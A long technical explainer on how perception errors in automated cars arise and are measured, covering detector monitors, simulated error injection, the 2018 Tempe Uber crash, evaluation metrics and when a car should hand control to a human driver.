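The proof assumes that the calibration images and the next image are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would not change how probable the data are. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) explains that data recorded over time violate this assumption because each observation depends on earlier ones and because the distribution can change.

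A guarantee on a detector's average miss rate can fail when the weather changes. Suppose one calibration image in 20 shows fog, and the detector misses 60% of objects in fog and 15% otherwise. The average is about 17%, which is within a 20% limit. But the images a car records in a fog bank aren't a random sample of all weather. It may record 36,000 foggy images in an hour and miss 60% of the objects in them. The guarantee can be loosened to allow for such a shift, but the amount depends on how far the new images differ from the old ones, which is unknown in practice, as Taylor and colleagues point out.

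Setting a separate threshold for each type of weather removes only the crudest part of the error, because "fog" covers everything from a visibility of 900 m to one of 50 m. *KEPT* (2026), on robots that navigate enclosed spaces in fog, found that a single safety margin was too small where sensing was poor and too large where it was clear, so it calibrated a margin for each of four levels of severity. A car could do the same with measured visibility, given enough labelled images at each level.

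Dependence between successive images often harms the average less than a shift does. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) sets out to explain why split conformal prediction, the simpler method behind conformal risk control, works well on time series despite this dependence. But a car can be in danger even when the average is correct, because misses come in runs. In the system studied in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker loses a stopped car ahead after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. A detector that misses 20% of objects evenly would almost never produce such a run, but one that misses the same object for two seconds and then detects it for eight would.

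*The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) lists several methods that adjust the guarantee during use. In forecasting, the true value arrives soon after the forecast, so the software can widen its margin after an error. A car that has missed a pedestrian doesn't receive the true answer, so it can't make this correction. Some monitors use a second model to predict errors instead of waiting for true answers, but they are only as reliable as that model.

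### Detecting unfamiliar images

A monitor is a program that runs beside the detector and warns when its output is likely to be wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with cameras that help aircraft land, measures how often a monitor accepts dangerous images and how often it rejects safe ones. Both rates are necessary because a monitor that always warns misses no failures but rejects every safe image. Many researchers instead report the AUROC, the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher warning score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

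One type of monitor looks for unfamiliar inputs (*out-of-distribution detection*). It stores the detector's internal signals for many images and warns when the signals for a new image are far from all of them. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested whether three such monitors could predict when a YOLO detector would miss a person in everyday photographs. The monitors' AUROCs were 0.53 to 0.54, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

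The reason is that difficult images are often familiar. A photograph of a person half hidden behind a van on a sunny day resembles thousands of training images, but the detector may still miss her, while a street with unusual buildings may cause no misses. Unfamiliarity and failure go together more often on drawings, paintings and bad-weather photographs, and on those images two of the three monitors reached 0.66 and 0.69, while the third stayed at 0.52.

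Zimmermann and colleagues did much better by training a monitor on examples of the detector's misses. Their monitor compares the detector's internal signals with those of DINO, a large general-purpose vision model, and warns when the two don't match. Its AUROC was 0.93 on everyday photographs. When the monitor was set to reject 5% of good images, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, up from 64.3% without the monitor.

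In bad-weather photographs, the share of people detected rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%, so the detector still missed more than a quarter of the people in images that passed the check. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85% for both ordinary and unfamiliar images, but its results average 34% over the six unfamiliar types. The monitor must also run a second large network, and the researchers have not yet measured the delay this causes.

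### Reading the detector's internal signals

Monitors that need less computation use only the detector's internal signals. According to *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026), an early one predicted whether an image's mAP would fall below a set value. But a detector can score well on an image and still miss a pedestrian, so newer monitors predict whether it has missed anything.

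Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, built such a monitor for CenterPoint, the lidar detector, and tested it on nuScenes. A scan counted as a failure if the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 11 m wide and 50 m long ahead of the car, which happened in 15% of scans. The monitor summarises the detector's internal signals with simple statistics, such as the mean and maximum, over four successive scans. Its AUROC was 0.70, against 0.69 for one scan at a time. At that failure rate, its published rates imply the following for every 1,000 scans:

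| Share of failures caught | False-warning rate | Failures caught | Failures missed | False warnings | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 76 | 76 | 203 | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 122 | 31 | 425 | 22% |
| 95% | 76% | 145 | 8 | 643 | 18% |

A car that slowed down at every warning from the monitor would do so in 55% of scans and still miss a fifth of the failures. When set to catch 99% of failures, every version of the monitor gave false warnings in more than 90% of the scans in which perception had not failed. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore describe it as a lightweight extra signal, not a safety assurance on its own.

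They also tested the detector's low confidence as a warning sign. It scored 0.44, worse than guessing, probably because the detector misses more objects in crowded scenes, where it is also more likely to find at least one object with high confidence. Clearly visible cars can thus raise the confidence even when the detector misses a pedestrian between them.

*LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) reports lower miss rates for camera detectors. On BDD100K, its monitor failed to flag 3% of the images in which Faster R-CNN had missed an object, and 13% of those in which DETR had. The paper gives no false-warning rate, but the monitor's AUROC for Faster R-CNN was only 0.72, about the same as the lidar monitor's, which suggests that the 3% came with many false warnings. On KITTI, an older and smaller collection of German street images, the monitor failed to flag about 20% of failures for both detectors.

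These tests check whether the detector has missed anything at all, which is a stricter standard than a car needs. Missing a parked car in a single scan rarely matters. A monitor that warned only when the detector repeatedly missed something in the car's path might raise fewer false warnings.

### Disagreement between sensors

Lidar can reveal something the camera missed, for example by recording a cluster of points at the kerb where the camera's detector draws no box. Suppose the camera misses 20 of 100 pedestrians and the lidar misses 10, independently. The lidar then detects 18 of the 20 the camera missed. In fog, the camera might miss 60 and the lidar 50, with 45 missed by both. Comparing the sensors would then reveal only 15 of the camera's 60 misses. The check is weakest in the weather that causes the most misses, unless one of the sensors is a radar that can pick out the pedestrian.

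Disagreement between sensors also produces false warnings, because a drain cover can return a radar echo and a bush can return lidar points. Yatbaz and colleagues and Keser and Knoll both describe this type of monitor, but neither tested one. Yatbaz and colleagues note that extra sensors used only for monitoring are not always worth their cost, but this objection applies mainly to camera-only cars.

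### How degradation detection works

Degradation detection checks the sensor data rather than the detector's output. A dirty or wet patch on a camera's cover stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves, so software can look for areas that never change. It can also measure sharpness, which falls when water blurs the image, and count the pixels that glare has turned completely white. A lidar with a dirty window picks up strong reflections from almost zero distance and records fewer points from the road. A covered radar loses the faint background reflections it normally receives from roads and guard rails.

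A vehicle can estimate visibility from how quickly contrast fades with distance. Suppose two identical lane markings stand out from the asphalt by 60 brightness levels at 20 m and by 30 levels at 40 m. By Koschmieder's formula, contrast shrinks by a factor of exp(20β) between the two distances. Here that factor is 2, so β is 0.035 per metre and visibility is about 87 m. This method works only by day and where the paint is equally worn. Lee used lidar to estimate fog density without markings, from the reflections just in front of the sensor.

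Late detections can also indicate that perception is failing. If the detector normally first finds oncoming cars at 90 m and now finds them at 30 m, it has been missing each of them for 60 m. Software can measure this without labels, because the detector eventually finds the cars. It could also check whether the detector finds traffic signs marked on a map. Neither check works on a road with no cars or signs. Signs and headlights are much easier to see than a pedestrian in a dark coat, so a detector could pass both checks and still miss the pedestrian.

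All these checks also need a warning threshold. An image of a dark country road has few edges and little contrast, much like one from a covered lens, so a sensitive check will often give false warnings at night. A less sensitive one will let the car continue into fog or glare, the failure that NHTSA suspects in Tesla's system. Even a perfect check of the view would not reveal a gap in the model. On a clear night with a clean lens, it would find nothing wrong while the detector missed a pedestrian wearing reflective strips.

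## How perception errors change braking and steering

A detector can miss a pedestrian 80 m away without affecting how the car drives, but missing someone on a crossing can kill them. To tell harmless errors from dangerous ones, researchers have to follow each error through tracking, prediction and planning and see whether it changes the car's speed or path.

### Simulating errors instead of sensors

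Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed doing this with a *perception error model*. A driving simulator already knows where every object is. The model takes this true list of objects, W, and adds errors, ε:

perceived objects = W + ε

A perception error model can delete an object, invent one, change its class or shift its position. Researchers give the planner the altered list of objects and watch what the simulated car does. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) recommends such models because they don't require simulating each sensor precisely.

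Piazzoni and colleagues wrote their error models by hand. Later researchers have trained theirs on recorded data so that the errors follow one another as they do in a real system.

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, compared six types of error. Their simulated car had to cross a one-way street through gaps between five other cars, which had the right of way and reached 54 km/h. It collided in about 1% of 8,695 runs without injected errors. In another 9,661 runs, the odds of a collision changed as follows:

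| Injected error | Odds compared with no injected error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One car missed | 5.2 times | 3.9 to 6.9 |
| Part of the view blocked | 4.9 times | 3.7 to 6.5 |
| All directions rotated | 2.5 times | 1.9 to 3.3 |
| Car that does not exist | 2.2 times | 1.5 to 3.2 |
| Data delayed | 1.8 times | 1.1 to 2.8 |
| All distances stretched or shrunk | 1.5 times | 0.7 to 2.7 |

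The ranking applies to one junction with a simplified planner and no pedestrians. The errors also occurred with probabilities of only 1% to 50%, so a constant error would probably be more dangerous than the table indicates.

Nascimento and colleagues also report that the errors brought the cars closer together, but this result is hard to accept. In half of the test conditions, the error-injection software decided once, at the start of each run, whether the error would occur, and it occurred in only about 18% of those runs. Yet the average smallest distance between the cars fell by 1.73 m, from 8.62 m. To produce that drop, the distance would have had to shrink by about 9.5 m in each affected run, which is more than the original average. Something else must have differed between the runs with and without the software. The collision odds do not appear to have this problem, because they did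 not rise when the errors were rare.

### How long a miss lasts

One missed image rarely matters, because the tracker can extend a pedestrian's track for a few images from her last known position and speed. A long run of misses is more dangerous. In the tests by Mahin and colleagues, YOLO11m found 55% of the labelled people in clear weather and 36% at night. At ten images a second, five images take half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 m. The probability that the detector misses someone in all five depends on why it misses her:

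| | Misses are independent | One cause hides her in every image |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 0.45⁵ = 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Night | 0.64⁵ = 0.11 | 0.64 |

The true figure probably lies between the two columns. Suppose a detector that has lost a pedestrian has a 10% chance of finding her again in each new image, so that a gap lasts one second on average. At night, the probability of five misses in a row is then 0.64 × 0.9⁴, or 0.42. Mahin and colleagues scored single images, so we can't tell from their results how long the gaps last. The labels also include distant people, so none of these figures is the probability of missing someone at a crossing.

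The tracker can add to the delay. To filter out false alarms, it may ignore a new object until the detector has found it in, say, three of the last five images. If the detector's misses were independent, a pedestrian would pass this test within her first five images 59% of the time in clear weather and 25% at night.

Piazzoni and colleagues tested how gaps in detection affected Apollo, an open-source driving system, as it followed another car to a red light. They varied how often Apollo received the car's position and how long each gap lasted. More frequent detection reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the longest gap mattered much more. If the gaps were short enough, Apollo could avoid a collision even when it rarely detected the car.

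Nascimento and colleagues found similar results. The odds of a collision were 2.3 times the baseline when errors came and went at random, and 3.9 times the baseline when an error either lasted for a whole run or did not occur at all. Errors were present for the same share of the time on average in both cases.

The effect of a perception error also depends on which object it involves. When Nascimento and colleagues hid or invented the first car in the row, the odds of a collision rose to 6.1 times the baseline. When they did the same with the third car, the odds fell to a quarter of the baseline. The planner probably chose a different gap, which happened to be safer at this junction.

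### When a detection comes late

In the earlier braking example, a car at 50 km/h detected a pedestrian 30 m ahead, braked half a second later and stopped 7 m short of her. If she is standing in the lane and the detection comes half a second later, the car still stops just in front of her, but if it comes a full second later, the car hits her at about 33 km/h. The car travels about 7 m in each half-second before it brakes, so the first half-second of delay uses up the margin and the second leads to a collision that could kill her.

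Nascimento and colleagues found a similar pattern when they delayed all perception data. A delay of 0.29 seconds produced no detectable rise in collisions, while 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of a collision. Delayed data show moving objects where they used to be. After 0.58 seconds, a car travelling at 54 km/h is almost 9 m from the position the planner is using.

### Wrong position, speed or class

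Random errors in position often do little harm. Piazzoni and colleagues shifted a pedestrian's position by a different random amount in each image, with a typical error of up to 12% in distance and 1.5 degrees in direction. At 30 m, this is up to 3.6 m along the road and 0.8 m to the side. The errors hardly changed how far from the pedestrian the car passed or stopped. In the test with a pedestrian standing in the road, Apollo failed even with perfect perception, so its planner was at fault.

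A constant error is more dangerous than a random one because averaging does not reduce it. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) models random noise, constant bias and sudden random jumps separately. A tracker that averages ten independent measurements reduces a random sideways error of 0.8 m to about 0.25 m. If a camera is knocked out of alignment and shifts every measurement by 0.8 m in the same direction, the average is still wrong by 0.8 m. The planner may then steer too close to a parked van, or brake for one that is outside the vehicle's lane.

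The direction of the bias also matters. When Nascimento and colleagues rotated the perceived scene 25 degrees to the right, the odds of a collision were 7.2 times the baseline. Rotating it to the left had no significant effect, probably because all the traffic came from one side. They found no significant effect from errors in distance either, but the confidence interval is too wide to rule out harm.

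Failing to estimate a pedestrian's speed can be worse than getting her position wrong. In another test, Piazzoni and colleagues gave Apollo a pedestrian's exact position in every image but made the tracker repeatedly register her as a new object. As the probability of this error approached one half, Apollo could no longer estimate her speed, so it did not predict that she would walk into its path and did not brake. Short tracking losses had been much less harmful when Apollo was following a car, because the car was already in its path.

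Misclassifying an object often doesn't change how the car brakes or steers. For example, a car that mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian can still brake. The error matters when it changes how the planner responds, as with the misread traffic signs that Liu and colleagues studied. It can also lead the software to mispredict how an object will move, since the software may predict that a vehicle will follow its lane and that a pedestrian will cross it.

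### False alarms and the car behind

A false alarm in the lane can make the car brake unnecessarily, while one on the pavement may have no effect. The danger from unnecessary braking depends on how long it lasts and how closely the next car follows. Suppose both cars travel at 50 km/h, one second apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the false alarm lasts for three images and the front car brakes at 6 m/s² for 0.3 seconds, the gap shrinks by about 2.4 m before the driver behind reacts. If the front car instead brakes to a standstill, the car behind hits it at a relative speed of about 32 km/h, even if it brakes equally hard.

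False alarms can also cause collisions by changing the car's plan. In the junction test, detecting cars that weren't there doubled the odds of a collision, perhaps because the planner then chose a worse moment to cross. The test had no traffic behind the car, so it did not measure the risk of rear-end collisions.

Developers can reduce needless braking by making the car wait for stronger evidence of a hazard before it brakes. But this also delays braking for real hazards, as it did in a fatal 2018 crash.

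### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental automated driving system and a human operator at the wheel. The road was dry and had street lighting. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed what the system recorded:

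| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
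| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The system reported no sensor failure, and it tracked the woman until the crash. But each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was walking across the road. When it kept one classification long enough to build a new history of her positions, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

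A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have been early enough for the car to stop. The car was then travelling at 72 km/h, about 48 m from the point of impact. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and made it build up over 1.4 seconds. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 m to stop.

When the system recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was only about 22 m from her. Uber had programmed the system to suppress emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because the company was worried about false alarms. The system didn't warn the operator when this second began. When it ended, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, so, as designed, it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 63 km/h.

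Immediate hard braking would still have cut the impact speed to about 31 km/h if the brakes had taken hold within 0.3 seconds of the system recognising the danger. This assumes that the car slowed at an average of 0.92 g (9 m/s²), which the police estimated was possible on that road. Uber's system had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with that braking active, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three, although Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

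The human operator, the last safeguard, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the six seconds before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the crash and braked only after it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture, including weak supervision of its operators, as a contributing factor.

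Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot avoid a collision. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that, by its own estimate, the new software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

### Scoring errors by their effect on the plan

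An ordinary detection score would not have revealed the danger in Tempe, because it counts boxes in single images and ignores lost motion history. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed scoring a detector by how much its errors change the car's plan. They give a planning network the true objects, then the detected ones, and compare the probabilities it assigns to the car's future positions. The measure of difference, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is

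D = Σ p · ln(p/q)

where p is the probability of each position with the true objects and q the probability with the detected ones.

In a simplified example, the planner can either brake or drive on. With the true objects, it gives braking a probability of 90% and driving on 10%. If the detector misses a pedestrian in the lane, these might change to 20% and 80%, so D is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.8), or 1.15. If it misses a distant parked car instead, the probability of braking might fall only from 5% to 4%, and D is about 0.001. Each error counts as one miss in the recall.

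When this measure and standard ones disagreed about which scene had the worse errors, people sided with the new measure 79% of the time.

In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) compared such scores with how well a car drove instead of with human opinion. They ran 16 detectors in a complete driving system in the CARLA simulator. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) predicted driving performance better than average precision, the type of score that includes mAP50. The researchers also warned against relying on planner-based measures alone. One possible reason is that planners may react differently to the same error, so the result depends on which planner is used.

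The NDS combines detection with the accuracy of what the detector reports about each object:

NDS = [5 · mAP + Σ(1 − min(1, e))] / 10

The five average errors, e, in the sum are those in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes such as whether a pedestrian is moving. If two detectors differ only in average speed error, with 0.2 m/s for one and 1.0 m/s for the other, the first scores 0.08 higher, while mAP50 would not reflect the difference. The mAP in this formula treats a detection as correct if its centre is close enough to the object's true centre, instead of requiring the boxes to overlap. Piazzoni and colleagues had recommended such a distance limit because Apollo coped well with misplaced boxes.

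### One network from camera to steering

The systems described so far pass a list of objects from one program to the next. An *end-to-end* network learns to turn camera images directly into a path or steering commands. It can use information that separate modules would discard. If a detector gives a grey shape at the kerb a score of 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, the shape never reaches the planner. An end-to-end network could still slow the car slightly. Its training also penalises errors that worsen the path, instead of giving a missed parked car the same weight as a missed pedestrian.

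Researchers often test these networks in an *open loop*, by feeding them recorded images and comparing their planned path with the one the human driver took. The plan never moves the car, so a mistake cannot affect the next image. In a *closed loop* test, usually run in a simulator, the car follows the plan. If it drifts 20 cm to the left, the next image shows the road from that position, and the car may drift further.

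Good open-loop results can therefore be misleading. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) found that average error in open-loop tests was very weakly related to driving quality. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested more simulated towns and found an even weaker relationship. Giving more weight to moments when the network was uncertain raised the correlation by 13% in CARLA. *iPad* (2025) reports that, among 20 saved versions of another end-to-end network, those with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in a closed loop. A likely reason is that the other vehicles in the open-loop test followed their recorded paths instead of reacting to the car.

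*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports more encouraging results for newer scores. A score that multiplies measures of avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress ranked driving systems almost the same way as closed-loop tests did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But the comparison covers only eight systems, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98. The paper suggests that some of the remaining disagreement comes from small deviations that grow in a closed loop.

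End-to-end networks have improved quickly in closed-loop tests. *PixelPilot* (2026) describes a network that combines vision, language and driving. On Bench2Drive, a set of simulated driving tasks, its driving score was 37 points higher than VAD's, and its success rate was 44 percentage points higher. VAD is an older end-to-end network, so this comparison does not show that a single network drives better than separate modules. The simulated car received a new plan only twice a second, or once every 7 m at 50 km/h.

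Perception errors are harder to isolate in an end-to-end network. The NTSB could trace the Tempe crash because Uber's system recorded a class and a predicted path for the woman at each moment. A network that outputs only a path leaves no such record. It also has no list of objects from which researchers could delete a pedestrian, as they can in a perception error model. Some end-to-end networks draw boxes around objects as an additional output, and PixelPilot outscored specialised detectors at this. But a correct box does not prove that the pedestrian affected the path the network planned.

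Closed-loop tests of such networks usually record what the car did wrong. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), for example, tests a camera-only planner in 90 four-second events, using a program that generates the camera images as the car moves. It counts collisions, driving off the road, traffic violations and needless stops. A collision in this test could happen because the network missed a car or because it detected the car but made a bad decision. Small steering errors also have little time to grow in four seconds.

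To investigate a particular failure, researchers can remove the pedestrian from the images and run the network again. If the planned path stays the same, she had no influence on it. The test does not show whether the network failed to detect her or detected her but gave her no weight.

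## How the choice between vehicle and human driver is made, and how errors distort it

A vehicle that can no longer see well enough can drive on more slowly, stop, or ask the human to take over. Handing over lowers the risk of a crash only if

system's risk > human's risk + risk of the transfer

and all three risks have to refer to the same road, weather and moment. A system that crashes less often than people do over a whole year may still be the worse driver in fog. The transfer has a risk of its own because somebody who normally drives well in fog may drive badly in the first seconds after looking up from a phone.

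### When handing over helps

Suppose 5% of trips are in fog and each transfer adds 1 crash per million trips. With these illustrative figures, also in crashes per million trips, the system is the better driver in clear weather and the human in fog:

| | System | Human driving from the start | Human after a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Fog | 20 | 8 | 9 |

If the system drives every trip, the average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20, or 1.95. If a perfect monitor hands over in fog and only in fog, the average falls to 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 9, or 1.40.

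A more realistic monitor might catch 70% of the foggy trips and give a false warning on 5% of the clear ones. The foggy trips contribute 0.05 × (0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 20), or 0.615, and the clear trips 0.95 × (0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1), or 1.045. The total is 1.66, which is about half the improvement a perfect monitor would achieve over letting the vehicle drive every trip.

| Who drives | Crashes per million trips |
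|---|---|
| Human on every trip | 2.30 |
| System on every trip | 1.95 |
| System, with handovers by the 70% monitor | 1.66 |
| System, with handovers by a perfect monitor | 1.40 |

A justified takeover prevents 11 crashes per million and an unnecessary one adds 2, but clear trips are 19 times as common as foggy ones. If a monitor catches 70% of the foggy trips, the benefit disappears once its false-warning rate reaches about 20%. Yatbaz and colleagues built a lidar monitor that caught 80% of detection failures with a false-warning rate of 50%. A fog monitor with those rates would raise the total to 2.46, worse than letting the human drive every trip.

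If the monitor gives a probability of fog, p, the car can compare the two expected risks. The system's risk is 1 + 19p, and the human's, including the transfer, is 3 + 6p. The human's is lower when p exceeds 2/13, so with these numbers the car should hand over control once the probability of fog passes about 15%.

The result depends heavily on how much risk the transfer itself adds. If a transfer in fog adds 12 crashes per million instead of 1, the human's risk after a takeover is 20, the same as the system's, and even a perfect monitor provides no benefit. The 70% monitor stops helping when a transfer adds about 9.3 crashes per million, because the benefit of its justified takeovers must also offset the harm from unnecessary ones.

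Handing over may not be the best choice even when the human is the better driver. If slowing down cuts the system's risk in fog from 20 to 5, letting it drive on slowly gives an average risk of 1.20, which is lower than with perfect handovers.

### How each estimate can be wrong

The car must first classify the weather correctly. If it classifies fog as clear air, it compares a system risk of 1 with a human risk of 3 and keeps driving, although the true risks are 20 for the system and 9 for the human. Degradation detection should prevent this, but its thresholds can be wrong too.

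The manufacturer may also misjudge how well its system drives in fog. Tests on quiet streets with thin fog could give an estimate of 6 crashes per million trips instead of 20. The car would then never hand over, however well it recognised fog, and the average would stay at 1.95. Fleet data correct such a mistake slowly. At the true rate of 20, a fleet should have two crashes in 100,000 foggy trips. But two crashes are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 2 to 72 per million, so the manufacturer couldn't tell whether the system was better or worse than a human with a rate of 9. Each software update can also change the system's rate.

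The human's rate is usually an average over many drivers, but the car hands over to one particular driver. If this driver's true risk in fog is 25, handing over raises the average to 2.25. Automation may itself increase drivers' risk, because people who let the car do most of the driving get less practice, and if the car hands over only in bad weather, they get that practice in the hardest conditions.

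A driver's readiness to take over varies from minute to minute. Suppose half of drivers are watching the road, and transferring control to them adds 1, while the other half are reading, and transferring control to them adds 15. The average transfer then adds 8. A car that used this average would always hand over in fog, because 8 for the human driver plus 8 for the transfer is less than 20 for the system. But the total for a driver who is reading is 23, so the system should keep driving or stop. Handing over only to attentive drivers would lower the car's overall average from 1.75 to about 1.68.

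### How weather and darkness change human crash risk

According to government statistics in the report by Neumeister and Pape, more than one in five crashes in the United States is related to weather. We can't judge how dangerous bad weather is from that share alone, because the share also depends on how much people drive in it. Studies of risk have to compare crash rates for similar amounts of traffic.

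Qiu and Nixon (2008) pooled earlier studies in *Effects of Adverse Weather on Traffic Crashes* and found that rain raised the crash rate by 71% and the injury rate by 49%, while snow raised them by 84% and 75%. In *Precipitation and Fatal Motor Vehicle Crashes*, Stevens, Schreck and colleagues (2019) matched fatal US crashes with weather-radar data and found that the risk of a fatal crash was 34% higher during rain or snow and about two and a half times as high in heavy precipitation.

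The type of crash matters when judging how dangerous snow is. In *Effects of Snowfalls on Motor Vehicle Collisions, Injuries, and Fatalities*, Eisenberg and Warner (2005) found that US states had 45% more crashes with only property damage on snowy days than on dry days, and 23% more with non-fatal injuries, but 7% fewer fatal crashes. Slower driving probably explains the difference. The first snowy day of the winter was deadlier than later ones, which suggests that practice matters and that drivers whose cars hand over control only when it snows may be at greater risk.

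To estimate the effect of darkness, Sullivan and Flannagan (2002) used the change to and from daylight saving time, which makes the same evening hour darker or lighter overnight while traffic and drivers' habits stay much the same. In *The Role of Ambient Light Level in Fatal Crashes*, they estimated that pedestrians were 3 to 6.75 times as likely to die in the dark as in daylight, depending on the situation.

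The evidence is weakest for fog, because it is patchy and brief and few instruments count the cars inside it. Experiments disagree about whether fog makes people drive faster. Snowden, Stimpson and Ruddle (1998) found that people in a simulator drove faster as visibility fell, because low contrast made their speed seem lower. But that simulator reduced contrast equally at all distances. When Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues (2012) made distant objects fade more than near ones, as real fog does, people overestimated their speed and slowed down. Drivers may still not slow down enough. With 50 m of visibility on a wet road, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react must stay below about 57 km/h to stop in time for a stationary car.

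If a human's risk in clear weather is 2 and rain raises it by 71%, it becomes 3.4. If the system's clear-weather risk is 1 and the transfer itself adds a risk of 1, the system should hand over only when its own risk in rain exceeds 4.4, more than four times its clear-weather risk. A system that is safer than the human in clear weather could therefore get much worse in rain and still be the better choice.

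### How quickly people take over

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the warning to the driver's first action, such as braking or steering. In *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found a mean takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, though the means of individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People reacted faster when the situation was urgent or when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and more slowly when holding a phone or tablet.

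*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied takeovers without an emergency. Twenty-six people in a simulator travelled at 70 mph (113 km/h) and took back control when they felt ready. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and at that speed a car covers about 800 m in the longest of those times. They took longer when they had been reading.

Drivers who take over quickly don't necessarily drive well. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) warned drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted faster but generally drove worse. Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2016) found that 79 drivers got their hands back on the wheel about as quickly after reading or watching a video as after doing nothing, but the readers and viewers strayed 8 to 9 cm further from the middle of the lane. Merat, Jamson and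 colleagues (2014) reported that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over.

In a simulator study by Li, Blythe and colleagues (2018), 76 younger and older drivers took over in clear weather, rain, snow and fog. They responded more slowly and drove worse afterwards in bad weather, particularly in snow and fog. This is the most relevant result for the handover rule, because drivers handle a takeover worst in the weather in which the system is most likely to request one.

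Avetisyan, Yang and Zhou (2024), in *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving*, also examined what happens when the warnings are wrong. They recruited 67 people for a desktop simulator study and analysed data from 44, because equipment faults spoiled the rest. The simulated Level 3 car drove at 35 mph (56 km/h) while participants played Tetris on a tablet, and it stopped if they did not take over within seven seconds of a warning. Each person made one drive with four correct warnings and another in which the second warning was a false alarm and the third never came.

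One group drove in fog after watching videos of automated cars malfunctioning, while the other drove in sunshine after watching videos of them performing well. Any difference between the groups could therefore be due to the videos rather than the fog.

Every 30 seconds the participants rated their own awareness of the situation from 0 to 3. Avetisyan and colleagues trained a model to predict these ratings from eye movements, heart rate, skin conductance and characteristics such as age. Its predictions were off by 0.71 points on average and had a correlation of 0.78 with the ratings. A car could use such a model to estimate the driver's readiness, but with errors of that size the model could easily confuse neighbouring ratings. The ratings themselves can also be wrong, because a driver who has overlooked a stopped lorry may honestly report being fully aware.

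Few experiments take place on real roads. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) compared the 26 people in the simulator with 12 who drove a Tesla on a British motorway. Takeover times followed a similar pattern in both groups, though the drivers on the road were somewhat faster, perhaps because they felt more need to hurry in a real car. But none of these takeovers was urgent. Real takeovers could also easily be slower, because participants in any experiment expect one within the hour, whereas the owner of a reliable car may go for months without one.

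### Level 2 and constant supervision

Level 2 needs no handover, but it works only if the driver notices the system's mistakes in time. Bocharov (2021) warns that a poor system can require such constant intervention that it gets in the way of driving, while a very good one can lead the driver to stop supervising it.

The second danger can make a better system less safe. Suppose one system makes a dangerous mistake every 100 km, and its alert driver fails to correct one in 10,000. That leads to one uncorrected mistake per million km. Another system makes a hundredth as many mistakes, one every 10,000 km, but its driver has relaxed and fails to correct one in 50. That leads to one uncorrected mistake per 500,000 km, twice the first system's rate.

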